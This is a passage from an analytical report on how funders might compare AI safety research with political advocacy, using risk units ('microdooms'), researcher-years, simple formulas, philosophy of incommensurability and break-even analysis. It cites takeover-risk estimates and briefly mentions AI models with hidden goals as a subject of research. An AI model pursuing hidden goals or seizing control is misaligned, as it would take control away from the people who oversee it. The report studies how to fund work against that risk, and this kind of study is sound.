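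| Early post, logarithmic, 1,100 people | 1.6 | 32 |
| Early post, linear | 1 | 50 |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, with 25% risk | 0.35 | 140 |
| The same, with 0.75% risk | 0.01 | 4,800 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low case | 0.0005 | 100,000 |

The 4,800 figure rests on inconsistent assumptions about the total risk, since no provision can cut the risk by 1 percentage point if the total is only 0.75%. If the provision instead removes a tenth of the total risk, the hearing averts 3.75 microdooms when that risk is 0.75% and 125 when it is 25%. The value of the student's researcher-year changes in the same proportion, so the hearing is worth about 360 researcher-years in both cases.

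People disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but that disagreement cancels out of the comparison when both kinds of work remove a share of the risk. Only the disagreement about the shares remains. The student said that nobody has measured how much research reduces risk and that the 5% was essentially made up.

Safety research might also increase the risk. One commenter on the student's post argued that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested assigning probabilities to each outcome, such as a 90% chance that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it adds 10%. The expected cut is then 8%. At even odds the expected cut is zero, so no number of researcher-years would be expected to remove as much risk as the hearing.

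### What political change removes

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated the risk of an AI takeover under different levels of political effort. His Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. His Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown in AI development. He put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a difference of 380,000 microdooms. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which cuts the difference to 260,000. He also said that much depends on how well governments carry out the plan.

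The revision alone amounts to 120,000 microdooms, or 2,400 hearings. The gap between two scenarios also doesn't measure the effect of moving from one to the other, because governments that signed such an agreement would probably have seen frightening evidence first, and that evidence might have made companies more careful.

The gap also can't be used to value attention until someone estimates how much the attention raises the chance of Plan A. With a 260,000-microdoom gap, the example hearing's 50 microdooms are equivalent to raising that chance by 0.02 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 10.02%, which is too small a change for anyone to detect.

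Greenblatt helped write *AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project's detailed version of Plan A, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts, then spend roughly the next decade on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, still gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan, according to an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The summary puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

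Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a range of 3% to 15%, along with the group's estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He argues that the plan assumes the political change it depends on. Giving China access to American algorithms and time to catch up would make the deal attractive in Beijing but unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that kept a large American lead would be unacceptable in Beijing. If he is right, leaders on both sides could fully understand the danger and still not agree, so making them more aware of it would raise the chance of Plan A by less than advocates expect.

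There are also estimates for smaller political outcomes. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated that each $85,000 to $105,000 given to Bores's campaign would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point, and that his election would cut existential risk by 0.02 percentage points. That is $42,500 to $52,500 per microdoom. Alignment research would do as much good per dollar if each researcher-year averted six to eight microdooms.

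In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) praised Neyman for publishing a calculation and set out to check it. Bores lost, which is weak evidence about a one-point change in his chances. Past elections give some evidence of what campaign money achieves, but there is no comparable evidence for the 0.02 points, and halving that figure doubles the price.

### A 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year

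ControlAI has published the most ambitious estimate. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimates that the group has about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the next few years with $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with $500 million a year.

They mainly argue that politicians don't know about the problem. In more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, they found that most had never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction. They also expect little opposition, because extinction would kill people of every party and income. They therefore don't think they need the hundreds of millions of dollars that American campaigns over abortion or marijuana can cost. They think they can expand this work because staff follow a set process and count the results. Their one staff member in Canada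 had no previous experience in policy but helped to bring about several parliamentary hearings.

The $50 million would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress and for teams as large as the British one in the other G7 countries and the EU. It would also buy around 2 billion ad views. The plan is detailed, but the 10% figure is not derived from it. Two of the three co-authors guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers. One had first listed the barriers to a ban and estimated the chance of passing each, but he set that calculation aside and relied on intuition because adding barriers to such a list always lowers the answer.

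Commenters on the post objected that the group had no forecasting record and had given no reason to think the chance at $500 million was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. Someone else replied that demanding such a record from every nonprofit would mostly protect the status quo. But one objector had asked only for something like past annual reports showing whether the group's predictions of costs and results had come true. That seems a fair request, and agreement between two colleagues is not much of a substitute.

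The expectation of little opposition also looks doubtful after an election year in which AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups. Nobody in those companies wants extinction, but they can still oppose a ban if they think the risk is small or that somebody else will build the technology anyway.

The exchange rate depends heavily on the guess. Suppose the campaign takes three years and costs $150 million, and that a ban would cut the risk by the same 26 points as Plan A.

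| Chance of a ban | Microdooms averted | Cost per microdoom | Needed from a $324,000 researcher-year to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26,000 | $5,800 | 56 |
| 1% | 2,600 | $58,000 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 260 | $577,000 | 0.56 |

At 10%, the campaign beats every published estimate for research in the earlier table. At 1%, only the average for the very unequal field beats it, and at 0.1%, five of the eight estimates do. These figures overstate the campaign's effect because they credit ControlAI with the whole chance of a ban, some of which would exist without the group.

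By the group's own numbers, returns diminish quickly. The first $50 million a year buys 10 points and the next $450 million buys 20, so each later dollar buys between a fifth and a fourth as much on average.

One commenter thought the campaign could make things worse, because warnings about AI had already prompted worried people to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments that learned what AI could do might start an arms race. ControlAI replied that those founders were an entrepreneur and a researcher doing what such people normally do, whereas a democratic government's decisions involve many people, which should favor caution. This reply is only partly reassuring, because governments did build nuclear weapons after scientists warned them what such weapons could do.

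### When each kind of work needs the other

All these prices treat alignment and governance as separate ways of removing risk. But Dickens argues in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* that technical and policy research reduce risk only when somebody acts on them. Plan A also depends on both kinds of work, because much of its benefit comes from giving alignment researchers more time.

Green-Lowe puts his view that policy research helps only through advocates into a formula. The expected value of governance work is roughly $Q \times P$, where $Q$ is the quality of the ideas and $P$ is the power of the advocacy. He meant governance ideas only, but people can apply the same form to alignment progress $A$ and governance $G$:

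$$R = kAG, \qquad \frac{\partial R/\partial G}{\partial R/\partial A} = \frac{A}{G}.$$

The expression on the right is the exchange rate, in units of alignment progress per unit of governance. It depends on how much of each already exists. For example, two invented worlds have 100 people each, every person contributes one unit, and $k$ is one microdoom. If the example hearing adds 0.625 units of governance, it is worth 50 microdooms in the first world.

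| | 80 in alignment, 20 in governance | 20 in alignment, 80 in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Microdooms averted | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| One more person in alignment adds | 20 | 80 |
| One more person in governance adds | 80 | 20 |
| The hearing averts | 50 | 12.5 |
| The hearing in alignment researcher-years | 2.5 | 0.16 |

The two worlds are equally safe, but the same hearing is worth 16 times as many researcher-years in the first as in the second. An even split of people between the two groups would avert 2,500 microdooms, so moving people towards the smaller group would reduce risk in both worlds.

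McAleese's figures of 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff would give an exchange rate of 1.2. Counting only the 79 people at advocacy organisations as governance raises it to 7.6. The formula therefore has the same problem of whom to count, and $G$ should also include official attention.

When the two inputs multiply, nobody can divide the credit for a joint result without choosing the order in which to count the increases. If the field grows from 60 people in alignment and 10 in governance to 80 and 20, the total risk removed rises from 600 microdooms to 1,600.

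| Who counts first | Credit to the 20 alignment people | Credit to the 10 governance people | Governance credit per person ÷ alignment credit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 200 | 800 | 8 |
| Governance | 400 | 600 | 3 |

Each group gets more credit when it is counted second, because its work then combines with everything the other group has added. If both report their credit as if they came second, they claim 1,200 microdooms together when the total rose by only 1,000. Two charities can overcount this way without being dishonest if each asks what would have happened without its own work.

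Economists often settle such disputes with the Shapley value, which averages each group's contribution over all the orders. Here it gives 300 microdooms to the alignment group and 700 to the governance group. This is a reasonable way to divide credit or costs. But to decide what to fund next, the funder needs the effect of adding one more person at the current totals, which in this example is 80 microdooms for governance and 20 for alignment.

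Political work can be converted into researcher-years by estimating how much extra time it would give researchers. If Plan A gave today's 600 technical researchers ten more years, that would add 6,000 researcher-years. Raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point would then add 60 researcher-years in expectation, though someone would still have to pay the researchers' salaries.

But in that scenario AI systems do most of the alignment research, and Astral Codex Ten puts their expected output at tens of billions of researcher-years. If we count 10 billion of those, raising the chance of Plan A by even 0.01 percentage points would be worth a million researcher-years. That increase would not justify giving up a million years of human research today, because the AI research may be much less useful, or may depend on what people work out beforehand.

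### Whether companies would adopt safety methods anyway

Many people, including Green-Lowe, dispute the product formula's implication that alignment progress achieves nothing without governance. He thinks most good alignment methods would spread by themselves, since developers and their managers want AI that reliably follows instructions but lack the knowledge to build it. Others add that unsafe AI is harder to sell and that several companies already pay for alignment research, so solving alignment may be more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry that can raise hundreds of billions of dollars.

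On this view the two kinds of work are closer to substitutes. Either good alignment methods or a law that stops dangerous systems would prevent the catastrophe, and the more likely one is to succeed, the less the other adds. Let $A$ and $G$ now be the chances that each succeeds, assumed independent. If $r$ is the risk when both fail, the risk removed is

$$R = r\left[1 - (1-A)(1-G)\right].$$

Another point of $G$ removes 0.6% of $r$ when $A$ is 40%, but only 0.2% when $A$ is 80%. Under the product formula, raising $A$ from 40% to 80% would instead double the value of another point of $G$.

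Many laws have the more modest aim of making companies use methods that already exist. For these, the question is how much companies would do unasked. Let $v$ be the share of good methods they adopt voluntarily, $A$ the share of the alignment problem that research has solved, and $G$ the share of the remaining methods that laws impose. Then

$$R = rA\left[v + (1-v)G\right].$$

With $A$ at 40% and $G$ at 10%, one point of governance progress is worth 4 points of alignment progress if companies adopt nothing voluntarily, 0.36 points if they adopt half, and 0.04 if they adopt 90%. A funder's guess about voluntary adoption can therefore change the exchange rate about a hundredfold.

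The evidence suggests that $v$ is well below one. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, gave the best company a score of 35%. It calculated that a company using every good practice already in place somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, has said that there are about 40 known, fairly easy measures that would remove much of the problem, but that he now expects companies to carry out far fewer of them than he once expected.

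Competition explains some of this. A commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* noted that companies sometimes welcome regulation but won't act alone, because only they would bear the costs. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that alignment probably carries a "safety tax" in money, computing power or time, as a safe car has to cost a little more than one without seat belts.

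Voluntary adoption probably varies a lot between alignment methods. Companies will quickly adopt a technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions better, because customers notice. A method that delays a release by three months to look for hidden goals brings in no customers. If the methods that matter most for preventing a takeover are mainly methods that delay releases, research on them depends on laws requiring their use much more than other alignment research does, and a single exchange rate for all alignment research would miss that difference.

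### A sound unit with unreliable inputs

Microdooms meet the tests for an exchange rate better than lobbying fees or staff hours do. They can be negative, so they can record harm. Converting an amount into microdooms and back returns the original amount, provided that both estimates assume the same world. Microdooms can be added up for small changes, but not for large ones when alignment and governance depend on each other. A funder can deal with that by estimating again after every big change.

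The inputs are the weak part of this calculation. Even without the low case and the mistaken 0.75%, the published estimates value the hearing at anywhere from 1.7 to 140 researcher-years. That range assumes the hearing averts 50 microdooms, which is an invented figure. If the hearing raised the provision's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points, the average effect Kang found for lobbying, and the provision cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the hearing would avert half a microdoom. The low end would then fall to 0.017 researcher-years. In dollars, one hearing could be worth as little as $5,700 or as much as $46 million, and this range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether to use the product formula or one of the alternatives.

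## Comparing them without a common unit

A funder who learns that one hearing might be worth $5,700 or $46 million may well give up on converting and rely on judgement. Funders who do this often say that politics and research can't be compared, a claim that can mean several things.

Suppose a funder has $972,000, enough for three researcher-years at $324,000 each. An alignment group would pay three people to look for hidden goals in AI models for a year. An advocacy group would run a campaign with a 50% chance (an invented figure) of getting Congress to hold the example hearing on loss of control, which Congress otherwise wouldn't hold.

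### No unit, no ranking or no good measurement

Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates a square's side to its diagonal. Mathematicians now measure both lengths with the real numbers, so things can seem incommensurable merely because nobody has found a common scale yet.

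Two things are incomparable if they have no ranking. Chang stresses that a missing unit doesn't rule out a ranking, since a judge can rank one essay above another without being able to say by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the words differently, calling two things incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. This report follows Chang's usage.

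There may also be a common unit that people measure badly, just as the North Sea holds a definite number of fish even though estimates of that number differ.

Chang argues that every comparison is made with respect to something. Two paintings may be easy to compare in price even if they are incomparable in beauty. If the funder cares only about the risk of catastrophe, grants can be ranked by a common unit, the amount each one changes that risk, and the difficulty is measuring it.

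A funder who also cares whether AI laws have democratic support, or whether AI concentrates power, may lack a common unit for comparing these goals. Some philosophers think human life and rights have a status that no price can express. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. People might feel the same about a citizen's access to a legislature. But Chang argues that people who would never sell a friendship would still pay to gain one. Likewise, an advocate who thinks it wrong to sell hearings still has to decide how much to spend seeking one.

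### The small-improvement argument

Raz's best-known example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be, so the careers aren't equal either.

The same argument works for the two grants. Suppose that after careful study neither seems better to the funder. The alignment group then improves its proposal by adding an extra $1,000 of computing power. If the grants had been equal, the alignment grant would now be better, but hardly any funder would think it was. Raz would conclude that the grants are incomparable.

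Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, proposes instead that such things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other, and imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. A tiny change in one respect shouldn't destroy comparability, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that plucking out a man's hairs one at a time never makes him bald, since losing a single hair never seems to make the difference.

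A simpler explanation is that people don't know which option is better. Chang replies that this can't always be right, because someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea knows how each tastes to them and may still find neither better, even if the tea is slightly improved. Her argument is convincing for taste, but nobody can judge with the same authority how much a grant lowers the risk of human extinction.

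For a funder who cares only about risk, I think ignorance is the better explanation. If two sealed jars of coins look about equally full, one may still hold fifty more than the other, so adding one coin to the left jar doesn't show which holds more. The $1,000 of computing power fails to settle the choice for the same reason.

The diagnosis affects what to do next. A funder who is merely ignorant should consider paying for better evidence, just as counting the coins would settle the question of the jars. If the grants are on a par, more evidence won't show that one is better, but Chang suggests that people can then commit to one option and so give themselves a reason to stick with it. Even if the grants are incomparable, *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* (Hsieh, 2007) argues that a choice between them can be justified.

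### Whether splitting a budget requires a rate

Many economists would say these distinctions make no practical difference, because the funder has to spend the money somehow. Their argument has four steps.

1. A funder with a limited budget has to divide it between research and political work, and giving everything to one is also a division.
2. Any division treats a hearing as worth some number of researcher-years.
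3. If different decisions imply different numbers, the funder wastes money.
4. So the funder should choose one number and use it everywhere.

The third step is sound when the hearings are equally good. Suppose one programme officer spends the price of ten researcher-years on a hearing, while a colleague turns down an equally good hearing at the price of two researcher-years and funds two researcher-years instead. Together they get one hearing and two researcher-years. For the same money, they could have had the cheaper hearing and ten researcher-years.

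The second step is too strong. A funder who gives up three researcher-years for one hearing but refuses to give up twelve for another has shown only that a hearing is worth between three and twelve researcher-years to them. Sometimes no constant rate fits a funder's choice. Suppose a budget can buy ten researcher-years, or three hearings, or four researcher-years and one hearing. Choosing the mixture wastes nothing, since neither alternative provides more of both. At a constant rate, however, the mixture beats ten researcher-years only if a hearing is worth more than six researcher-years, and it beats three hearings only if a hearing is worth less than two. The mixture can still be the right choice if research and politics multiply each other's effects, because the other two options would then achieve nothing.

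A funding decision also isn't evidence that the exchange rate it implies is right. If a board can't agree and splits the money in half, an analyst can work out the rate that would have justified the split, even if no board member believes it. Using last year's split to defend this year's is circular.

Defenders of a single rate also argue that people without one can be led into losing money. Suppose the funder considers the campaign neither better nor worse than three researcher-years, and swaps the research for the campaign. The funder then swaps the campaign for 2.9 researcher-years, which also seem neither better nor worse than the campaign, and has lost a tenth of a researcher-year. Repeating this could use up the whole grant.

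Someone can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than what they have already given up. The philosopher John Broome suggests something similar. On his view, someone who chooses a legal career over a musical one also rejects every worse musical career, and later taking one of those is irrational only if they still endorse the original choice. The rule requires good records, because a colleague who didn't know about the earlier swap might accept the 2.9 researcher-years.

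So a funder can avoid waste without knowing the exact value of a hearing, by looking at all its grants together and checking whether another set would provide more of one kind of work and no less of the other. The two programme officers would have caught their mistake that way.

### What one number does to the people who use it

In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) define "commensuration" as comparing different things by a common metric, and treat it as a form of power as well as a technique. The funder's choice shows why. If the foundation values a hearing at seven researcher-years in its spreadsheet, the campaign is worth 3.5 and beats the research grant, but at five it is worth 2.5 and loses. Whoever edits that cell can move $972,000 from one group to another, perhaps without any discussion of Congress or AI.

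Numbers also change what people do. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers?*, note that earlier scholars emphasised how statistics depict things such as crime, while newer research examines how governments use numbers to manage, for instance by sending police to where crime is currently happening. A funder could likewise use a price per hearing to steer advocacy groups as well as to describe their work. If the funder rewards hearings, the groups have a reason to seek the easiest ones, including hearings on beating China. Mennicken and Espeland also note that composite measures often circulate without their original context and look precise even when they aren't. A small example is the fellowship for video makers that advertised 120 viewer-minutes per dollar without adjusting for who was watching.

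Espeland and Stevens also discuss the political stakes of calling things incommensurable. Doing so can protect something from being traded away. It can also protect a foundation from criticism, because applicants can dispute a published rate of five researcher-years per hearing more easily than a programme officer's instinct.

### Political will as the bottleneck

In a 2026 online post, the head of a think tank that briefs European and international officials argued that a lack of political will, not of research, now limits AI safety. The think tank's head also told readers to discount the argument because it came from someone who does this work for a living.

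Part of the evidence is that companies leave known safety measures unused, and the rest is about officials. The author estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they met at international forums hadn't taken the first step towards understanding the danger. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised concerns like loss of control, and under 1% explicitly discussed human extinction or permanent loss of power.

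A commenter doubted that existing safety measures are good enough, in which case enforcing them wouldn't solve the problem. The author replied that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but that applying the known measures would show whether they work.

The evidence shows that political understanding is scarce, but not that more of it is cheap to get. A farm short of water may still do better to buy fertiliser if a well costs too much. The post compares the 3,907 non-governmental organisations admitted as observers to the UN's climate body with about 45 non-technical organisations in AI safety, and treats the gap as room to grow. But the climate example could also mean that thousands of organisations can work for decades and still get slow results. The post also cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and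 infers that one meeting with an official achieves almost nothing. If officials need many meetings, changing one official's mind costs far more than a single briefing.

Taken literally, a bottleneck implies an extreme exchange rate. If the risk removed is $k\min(A,G)$, where $A$ is alignment progress and $G$ is governance, then another unit of alignment removes no more risk whenever $A$ exceeds $G$. The author doesn't go that far, since the post recommends several kinds of research, including demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, which the author uses in briefings.

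It also suggests changing the ratio in American governance work from one advocate for every 3.6 researchers to one for one, or even three advocates for every researcher. With logarithmic returns, if one to one is best, the next advocate is worth 3.6 researchers, the rate given earlier. If three to one is best, doubling the number of advocates does three times as much good as doubling the number of researchers, and the next advocate is worth nearly 11 researchers. These rates are for governance researchers and are little help in valuing alignment researchers.

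*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) used the same kind of reasoning and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Fox, who works on AI policy at a Berlin think tank, thought costly safety laws stood little chance while the public ignored AI. He proposed that governments fund alignment research in the meantime, because it is cheap and divides political parties less. He estimated that the world spends under $400 million a year on it, and that 11 countries could raise this almost tenfold by contributing 1% of their research budgets.

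Fox's plan needs political attention too, since legislators would have to vote for the money, so attention can be converted into researcher-years without considering extinction risk. An extra $3.5 billion a year would pay for about 11,000 researcher-years, so a hearing that made the fund 0.1 percentage points more likely would be worth about 11 researcher-years for every year the fund lasted. This estimate is too high, because the field has only about 600 technical staff and couldn't absorb so much money quickly.

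Fox expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, and alarm about AI spread through Congress 18 months later. Broad legislation remained stalled, so his diagnosis still partly holds. But alignment research is less short of money than it was, because Coefficient Giving has quickly expanded its technical funding.

### Asking the people who run the field

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Respondents could pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth, picked by 15% of the 58 people who answered the question.

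The result is less dramatic than the ranking suggests. If everyone had used all three votes at random, each sub-field would have got about 12 votes. The list also had several kinds of political work, so someone who favored politics could give all three votes to it. And votes don't show how strongly people hold their preferences, so someone who thinks a dollar for advocacy does 5% more good than a dollar for research votes the same way as someone who thinks it does fifty times as much.

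Respondents also rated, on a scale from −2 to +2, whether people working on existential risk should put fewer or more resources into particular dangers. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who gave even odds of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources, and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. One critic noted that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one danger means less for another, while others may have wanted everything to grow.

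The same critic thought the organisers had invited people who already shared a worldview and given them memos promoting some of the answers. One organiser agreed that the group was selected, but thought many attendees had formed their views earlier and probably answered before reading the memos. The survey is useful evidence that people who know the field well would now expand political work first. For the exchange rate, it implies only that many of them think the next dollar does more good in political work than in technical research.

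### Fixed shares

A foundation could also give, for example, 60% of its budget to alignment and 40% to governance every year. This lets organisations plan ahead and avoids an argument over every grant. It also has some theoretical support, because with logarithmic returns, a funder that provides nearly all the money in both fields should divide it in proportion to the constants $k$, whatever the size of the budget. A 60:40 split is right if doubling alignment work does 1.5 times as much good as doubling governance work.

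The rule works badly for a funder who is one of many. In the earlier invented example, with $300 million for alignment, $30 million for governance and equal constants, giving another $30 million to governance adds about $0.69k$. Splitting it evenly adds

$$k\left(\ln\frac{45}{30} + \ln\frac{315}{300}\right) \approx 0.45k,$$

about a third less. A better rule would set target shares for the whole field and have the funder fill the gap. Even then, the funder needs to revise the shares when circumstances change, as they did in September 2026.

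### Separate scores

Another method lists what each grant would provide without adding anything up. Suppose four groups each ask for $972,000. The figures in the table are invented.

| Grant | Researcher-years | Chance of the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment group | 3 | 0% |
| Advocacy group | 0 | 50% |
| Second advocacy group | 0 | 30% |
| Technical group that also briefs Congress | 2 | 25% |

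The second advocacy group can be ruled out without an exchange rate, because the first offers a better chance at the same cost. The remaining three can't be ranked without one. Choosing the technical group over the alignment group gives up one researcher-year for a 25% chance of the hearing, which makes sense only if the hearing is worth more than four researcher-years. Choosing the technical group over the first advocacy group makes sense only if the hearing is worth less than eight. A funder who picks the technical group has therefore valued the hearing at between four and eight researcher-years, perhaps without realising it.

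Many organisations go further and add the scores up, which is often worse than using an explicit rate. Suppose reviewers score each proposal out of five for how much it would achieve if it worked, its chance of working, and its neglectedness. The research gets 3, 4 and 1. The campaign gets 5, 1 and 5, the last because few others fund such campaigns, and wins by 11 to 8. But the first two scores should be multiplied, and on those alone the research wins by 12 to 5. How much neglectedness should offset that lead depends on its weight, which the simple sum sets arbitrarily.

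### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis keeps the exchange rate but asks only which side of a threshold it falls on. The campaign costs as much as three researcher-years and has a 50% chance of producing the hearing. It is therefore the better grant only if the hearing is worth more than

$$\frac{3}{0.5} = 6 \text{ researcher-years}.$$

It makes no difference to this decision whether the hearing is worth 20 researcher-years or 2,000.

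Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, finds a similar threshold. In his model, policy work is more cost-effective than alignment research unless researchers have close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help. The model counts a donation to research only if it decides whether alignment is solved. Dickens guessed that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion, with enough uncertainty about both that a donation still had some chance of being decisive. Policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research under these guesses, and over a thousand times under more pessimistic ones.

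Dickens chose policy before he built the model, and says that if the model had disagreed, his first response would have been to change it. His factor of three is therefore weak evidence. The 50% threshold is more useful, because readers who distrust his inputs can judge whether the chance is anywhere near it. Anyone who accepts the rest of his model and thinks the chance is 10% can favor policy without deciding whether the factor is three or a thousand.

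The campaign's threshold of six researcher-years is easier to judge when translated into the effect the hearing would need to have on legislation. If the provision on loss of control would cut the risk by 1 percentage point, the required effect depends on how much risk a researcher-year removes. The table uses five of the estimates from the comparison by risk.

| Microdooms averted by one researcher-year | How much the hearing must raise the provision's chance |
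|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.02 percentage points |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4.9 | 0.29 |
| 29 | 1.7 |

The half-point increase assumed for the example exceeds the break-even figure in every row but the last. The 0.05 points that Kang found for lobbying on an average energy policy exceeds only the first. At 2 microdooms per researcher-year, the hearing has to raise the chance by 0.12 points, which means that about one in 830 such hearings must lead Congress to enact a provision that it would otherwise have rejected or ignored. Many people who know Congress would probably think that likely, but a provision that removed a percentage point of risk would be a major law. If the provision removes only 0.1 points, about one in 83 hearings must succeed, and it is much less obvious that so many would. The funder also has to subtract any harm from the hearing, such as a greater chance of a law that blocks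 state safety rules.

A threshold doesn't help much when it falls in the middle of the plausible range. If the campaign had only a 5% chance of producing the hearing, the hearing would have to be worth 60 researcher-years for the campaign to match the research. If the hearing averts 50 microdooms, the campaign comes out ahead under three of the eight published estimates of a researcher-year's effect, and the research comes out ahead under the other five. The funder could then reasonably pay for better evidence before deciding.
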